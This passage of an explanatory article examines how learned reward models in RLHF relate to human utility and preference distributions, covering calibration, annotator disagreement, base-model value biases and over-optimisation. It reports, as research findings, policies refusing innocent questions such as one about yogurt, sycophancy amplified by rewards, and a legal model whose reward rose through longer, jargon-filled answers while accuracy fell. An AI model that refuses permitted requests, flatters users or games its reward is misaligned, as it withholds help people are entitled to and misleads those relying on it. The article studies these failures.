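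$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss is the information that the features discard. The agreement cost measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting the score.

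They illustrate this with the earlier two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the network's only feature is the same for A and C. A beats B 67% of the time and C beats B 33% of the time, so when A and C are treated as the same response, the results average to an even split. Equal scores fit that split perfectly, and the agreement cost is zero. A second feature that separates A from C removes the embedding loss but reveals the cycle. The best scores are still equal, and the loss of 0.057 per comparison between different responses is now entirely agreement cost.

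In this example, the richer features don't change the total loss. More generally, they can't increase it if training finds the best possible score, because that score doesn't have to use the extra features. But Dong and colleagues report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. Any rise beyond that point must come from how they fitted the score, not from the features.

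Their real data were ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They represented each item with a small pretrained text encoder and varied the number of dimensions. As that number rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost increased, as the theory predicts. The best number depended on the dataset. Only MT-Bench involves chatbot responses, and the encoders were not trained reward models, so the results support the general pattern better than any particular recommendation.

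Training the features and the score together doesn't reliably find a good balance. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated rounds in which high-scoring responses become more common and the model is then refitted. Both the information lost and the frequency of cycles can rise between rounds. The process settles only when all the responses still in use have the same reward, because otherwise the higher-scoring ones would keep becoming more common.

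Coarse features can therefore make a divided population look like one consistent person. A small agreement cost may mean that people agree, or that the network can't distinguish between the responses people disagree about.

### Can the reward still be a utility or a distribution?

Most of these effects would disappear if all the comparisons came from one person whose choices fit a Bradley-Terry score exactly, and if the network could express that score. Any connected set of comparisons would then lead to the same gaps between rewards, so adding a response C or copies of A wouldn't change the gap between A and B. In that case, the reward could be her utility in units of her choice noise, or the log of her preference distribution.

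When the fit isn't exact, the reward can't be read without qualification as either a person's utility or the population's average utility. Adding C to the dataset changes neither utility for A, but it can change A's reward, because the reward is a particular network's best fit to a particular set of comparisons. A different set can even reverse which of two responses gets the higher reward. Best-of-$N$ data are a further exception, since they produce finite reward gaps even though the judge's choices contain no information about strength of preference.

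A developer can check this for a reward model by collecting comparisons against a different set of alternatives and training again. If the reward gap between A and B changes by more than sampling and training noise would explain, at least one of the two gaps didn't measure anyone's utility. A stable gap would be some evidence that it does, though networks with the same features could make the same mistake twice.

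## What do tests of trained reward models show?

If reward gaps are log-odds, a gap of 1.1 should mean that people choose the higher-scoring response about 75% of the time. Both the utility reading and the density reading depend on this, and researchers can check it on comparisons the reward model hasn't seen.

### Do the predicted probabilities match people's choices?

A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, across all the pairs where it gives one response a 75% chance of being preferred, people should choose that response 75% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups pairs by predicted probability and averages the difference between the prediction and the observed frequency across the groups.

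*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated on new comparisons of the same kind. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them a little more often than the gaps between their scores implied.

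The predictions of later models have often needed correcting. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used half of the data to adjust the predictions of published reward models, because the models might be overconfident. This brought the predictions closer to the observed frequencies in both plotted datasets. *WildReward* (2026), which learns from real conversations with users, reports an average error below 3%, but only after fitting a scale and an offset that turn score gaps into probabilities.

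A wrong scale is a bigger problem for the density reading than for the utility reading. If every gap between rewards is twice as wide as it should be, the rewards can still be a utility in different units, but their exponentials are proportional to the square of $p^*$.

Much of the miscalibration looks like estimation error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several ways for a reward model to estimate its own uncertainty, and found that the size of the network and the model it started from affected performance most. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested models on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. (*InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward calibrated if it rises evenly with a response's rank among 100 alternatives, but neither a utility nor a log-probability has to do that.)

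A reward model can pass a calibration test without correctly predicting how people divide on any particular pair. Suppose everyone prefers the same response in half of all pairs, and people split evenly on the other half. If a model identifies the preferred response in the first half but can't distinguish the two halves, its best prediction for every pair is a 75% chance that the response it favours wins. With one label per pair, the favoured response wins 75% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though the actual share of people who prefer that response is 100% in half the pairs and 50% in the rest.

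### Are the gaps smaller where people disagree?

Detecting this problem takes several votes on each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual votes behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It counted a pair as contested if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had a strong preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calculated how many annotators side with the majority on an average pair. In the table, κ measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

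| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Contested pairs | κ | Average share in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 39% | 0.27 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | 24% | 0.39 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 7.6 on average | – | – | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues also classified the causes of disagreement in samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, for example, the two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed in 20% and 32% of the samples, respectively, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%.

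These causes look more like lasting differences in taste than lapses of attention, which is evidence against reading a pooled reward as one person's utility plus noise. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and collected no repeat judgments, so they couldn't measure how often the same person would judge the same texts differently a second time.

They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority's choice or every vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. If reward gaps reflect vote shares, contested pairs should have smaller gaps than other pairs. The score in the next table is roughly the probability that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random other pair, so 0.5 is chance.

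| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority choices | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | – |
| A normal distribution of scores per response | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Every model that outputs a single score did slightly worse than chance. This is unsurprising for models trained on majority choices, which leave out disagreement. It is a real failure for models trained on every vote, since smaller score gaps on contested pairs would have lowered their loss.

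The gaps weren't meaningless, however. On MultiPref, the model trained on every vote gave its favoured response an average probability of 67% where annotators agreed on a winner, and 58% where most of them called a tie. So it partly recognised evenly matched responses, but not divisive ones. (If the comparison group included the ties, their small gaps would have lowered the scores in the table somewhat.)

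The result means that a developer can't infer the population's vote shares, or its preference distribution, from the score gaps of models like these. It doesn't refute the theory of what training would find with unlimited data, since these datasets contain only about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs. The model in the last row, which uses a method related to distributional preference learning, shows that the texts contain some information about where people will disagree. That model also learned from ties and from whether preferences were strong or slight, so its advantage doesn't come only from having a distribution of scores.

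The language model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested also often picked a winner when annotators disagreed. It did so in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs, compared with 73% of pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, then compared these judgments with the scores of six leading reward models. The difference between a model's scores for the two responses correlated less with people's average preferences among contested or evenly matched pairs. Part of that drop would occur even with a good reward model, because correlations fall when the human averages barely differ within a group of pairs.

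In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. They compared these estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model. For prompts with one correct answer, the correlation was 0.80 and the predictions differed from the estimates by an average of 16 percentage points. For prompts with several correct answers, the correlation was 0.57 and the average difference was 26 points. The correlation also fell from 0.73 on the kinds of data used in training to 0.38 on other datasets, as one would expect from estimation error. The annotators' estimates are also guesses about what other people would prefer.

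### Can graded labels help?

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to teach the reward model about disagreement without collecting more human votes. They had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and changed the loss to require a wider gap in reward where those votes agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.38, was when prompts with several correct answers came from unfamiliar datasets, but there were only 34 such pairs.

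When several people have voted on the same pair of responses, a developer can train on the share of votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) does this for language models that judge responses, training them to state the average of the annotators' labels as a probability. Halpern and colleagues use vote shares to train a small set of reward models, each casting a weighted vote on every pair. They aim to make the models' weighted vote share for each response match the share of people who prefer it. They prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of annotators.

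In experiments, two to four reward models together often predicted vote shares better than any single model that predicts only a winner. This is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry model also gives probabilities. If 60% of people prefer A, a model that predicts only that A wins is treated as predicting 100% and has a squared error of 0.16, while a single score that predicts 60% has an error of zero. So the experiments show that several rewards can represent disagreement, but not that one score couldn't have predicted the same vote shares.

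### Length, tone and refusals

Although individuals disagree about length, Zhang and colleagues note that annotators as a group often favour longer responses. The Luce rule, combined with a $p^*$ that resembles a language model's distribution, would favour short texts, so this preference counts against that combination. The utility reading is consistent with the preference because a utility can rise or fall with length.

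Whether a reward favours a style can depend on whether one counts wins or averages scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that responses that agree with the user can win nearly all their comparisons and still have a lower average reward than the others. For example, suppose every response that disagrees with the user has a reward of 0, while 95% of those that agree have a reward of 3 and the other 5% have −100. The agreeing responses win about 90% of comparisons, but their average reward is −2.15.

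Some reward models also overvalue the responses of particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by a reward model's scores with those implied by people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Correcting the mismatch for two language models also improved the match for others not used in the correction. This suggests that the reward model was responding to features that several language models share.

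A reward model can also reward a common sign of quality instead of the quality itself. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained to put harmlessness first refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another harmlessness model that the researchers had kept out of training penalised them. The problem didn't arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is correct.

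The two reward models are supposed to measure the same thing, so at least one of them is wrong about refusals. A likely explanation is that refusals usually win when the request is harmful, and too few training comparisons included a refusal that lost. Neither interpretation of the reward predicts how a network will score responses to prompts that its training comparisons hardly cover.

A confident tone can mislead in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer and used more citations and legal jargon. This shows how much damage a flawed reward can do, but not how often rewards learned from human comparisons have this flaw.

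### Values that come from the base model

Researchers can find exactly which one-token responses a reward model scores highest by having it score every token in its vocabulary as a response. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced this search. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten leading reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Each model was built on Llama or Gemma, open language models from Meta and Google respectively.

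On a prompt for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across 54 prompts, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends", a moderate difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The original language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

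To see whether comparisons could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from a small Llama model and one from a small Gemma model, on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It largely disappeared only with roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even then, a reward model based on Qwen, another open family, differed from both. The difference was also large in two models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves the network's ability to generate text.

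The choice of base model affects the learned reward, which wouldn't happen if the reward were simply the annotators' utility or the log of their preference distribution. Few comparisons bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the network relies on what it learned in pretraining. The effect is mainly estimation error, because more comparisons usually narrow the differences between reward models built on different base models. Comparing two reward models from the same family could easily miss it.

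A KL penalty can make the bias worse, because the base model's bias may affect the policy through both the reference model and the reward. Suppose the reference model outputs "Love" three times as often as "Freedom", and the reward model inherits this bias and scores "Love" 0.1 higher. With a KL coefficient β = 0.1, the optimal policy outputs "Love" about eight times as often as "Freedom".

### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

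Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. Lambert calls this "a proxy for a proxy", since the aim is a good policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes two versions of a reward model, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, that predicted preferences about equally well. Training with the larger one produced a notably better policy.

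In a small example, three responses are worth 2, 1 and 0 to people, and two reward models each order one pair incorrectly.

| Response | Worth to people | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both reward models have an accuracy of two thirds and a correlation of 0.5 with what the responses are worth. The first model wrongly ranks B above A, at the top of the order, and the second wrongly ranks C above B, at the bottom. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often, the average worth is 1 before optimization, and the optimal policies perform as follows.

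| β | Average worth with the first reward model | Average worth with the second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Strong optimisation against the first model loses all the improvement that gentle optimisation gained. A reward model that predicts choices well can still be a poor objective. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes about the highest-reward responses do the most harm, because optimisation keeps moving the policy towards those responses.

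Accuracy on a benchmark can also be misleading because benchmarks mostly contain responses from models other than the policy being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only responses from the current policy.

### What happens as optimisation goes further?

As a policy moves away from the reference model, its reward can keep rising while the true quality of its responses levels off or falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the best-known demonstration of this over-optimisation to Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They found that optimising a policy against an imperfect reward model could eventually lower the policy's score from a stronger "gold" model.

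Newer studies use a similar design. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human annotators, to label the comparisons for training much smaller reward models. *APLOT* (2025) had a language model write several responses to each of 300 prompts, picked the one with the highest reward, and scored it with a gold model. For several reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell when the pick was from more than about 19 responses (a KL divergence of 2), but it kept rising with the paper's own reward model.

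An exact reward couldn't cause such a decline under either reading. Lowering β raises the policy's average reward, and the higher a response's reward, the more often people choose it over any given alternative. So as β fell, the policy would win more comparisons with the reference model, even if it became much less varied than $p^*$. If people instead prefer the policy's responses less often, that suggests errors in the learned reward, so it isn't evidence for one reading over the other.

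Optimisation also selects for those errors, because a policy produces a response more often if its reward is mistakenly high. But ordinary noise isn't enough to make quality fall. If errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed with the same spread, half of any rise in reward reflects a real rise in quality. Quality falls only if the errors are worse than this, such as when the policy moves towards unfamiliar texts where the reward is much too high.

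Even a perfectly calibrated reward gives diminishing returns. A response that already wins 95% of its comparisons has little room to improve, so its reward can rise a lot without people noticing much improvement.

Gold models are convenient because they can score any number of responses, but they may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings instead. They took existing texts, including summaries and translations, and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores, just as the KL-penalised optimum does. The proxy was either one person's ratings, with the other raters supplying the human standard, or the scores of GPT-4o. For a small KL divergence $d$ from the original mix, they prove that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

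$$A\sqrt{d} + B\,d.$$

$A$ depends on the covariance between the proxy and human ratings. $B$ measures how the gain bends as the weight shifts towards the highest-scoring texts, and a negative $B$ means the gain starts to level off. In the example with three responses, $A$ is 0.58 for both reward models, but $B$ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. At $d$ = 0.1, the predicted gains are 0.13 and 0.23.

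Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest. Predictions using both had smaller errors than those using $A$ alone. This is direct evidence from human ratings that a proxy's average correlation with them doesn't determine how much optimisation will help. But the tests covered divergences only up to 0.1, far below the 2 at which gold scores began to fall in *APLOT*. They also reweighted existing texts, whereas a trained policy writes new ones. When the researchers trained a policy with DPO, the gain, measured by a reward model rather than people, was about half of what reweighting would have given at the same divergence.
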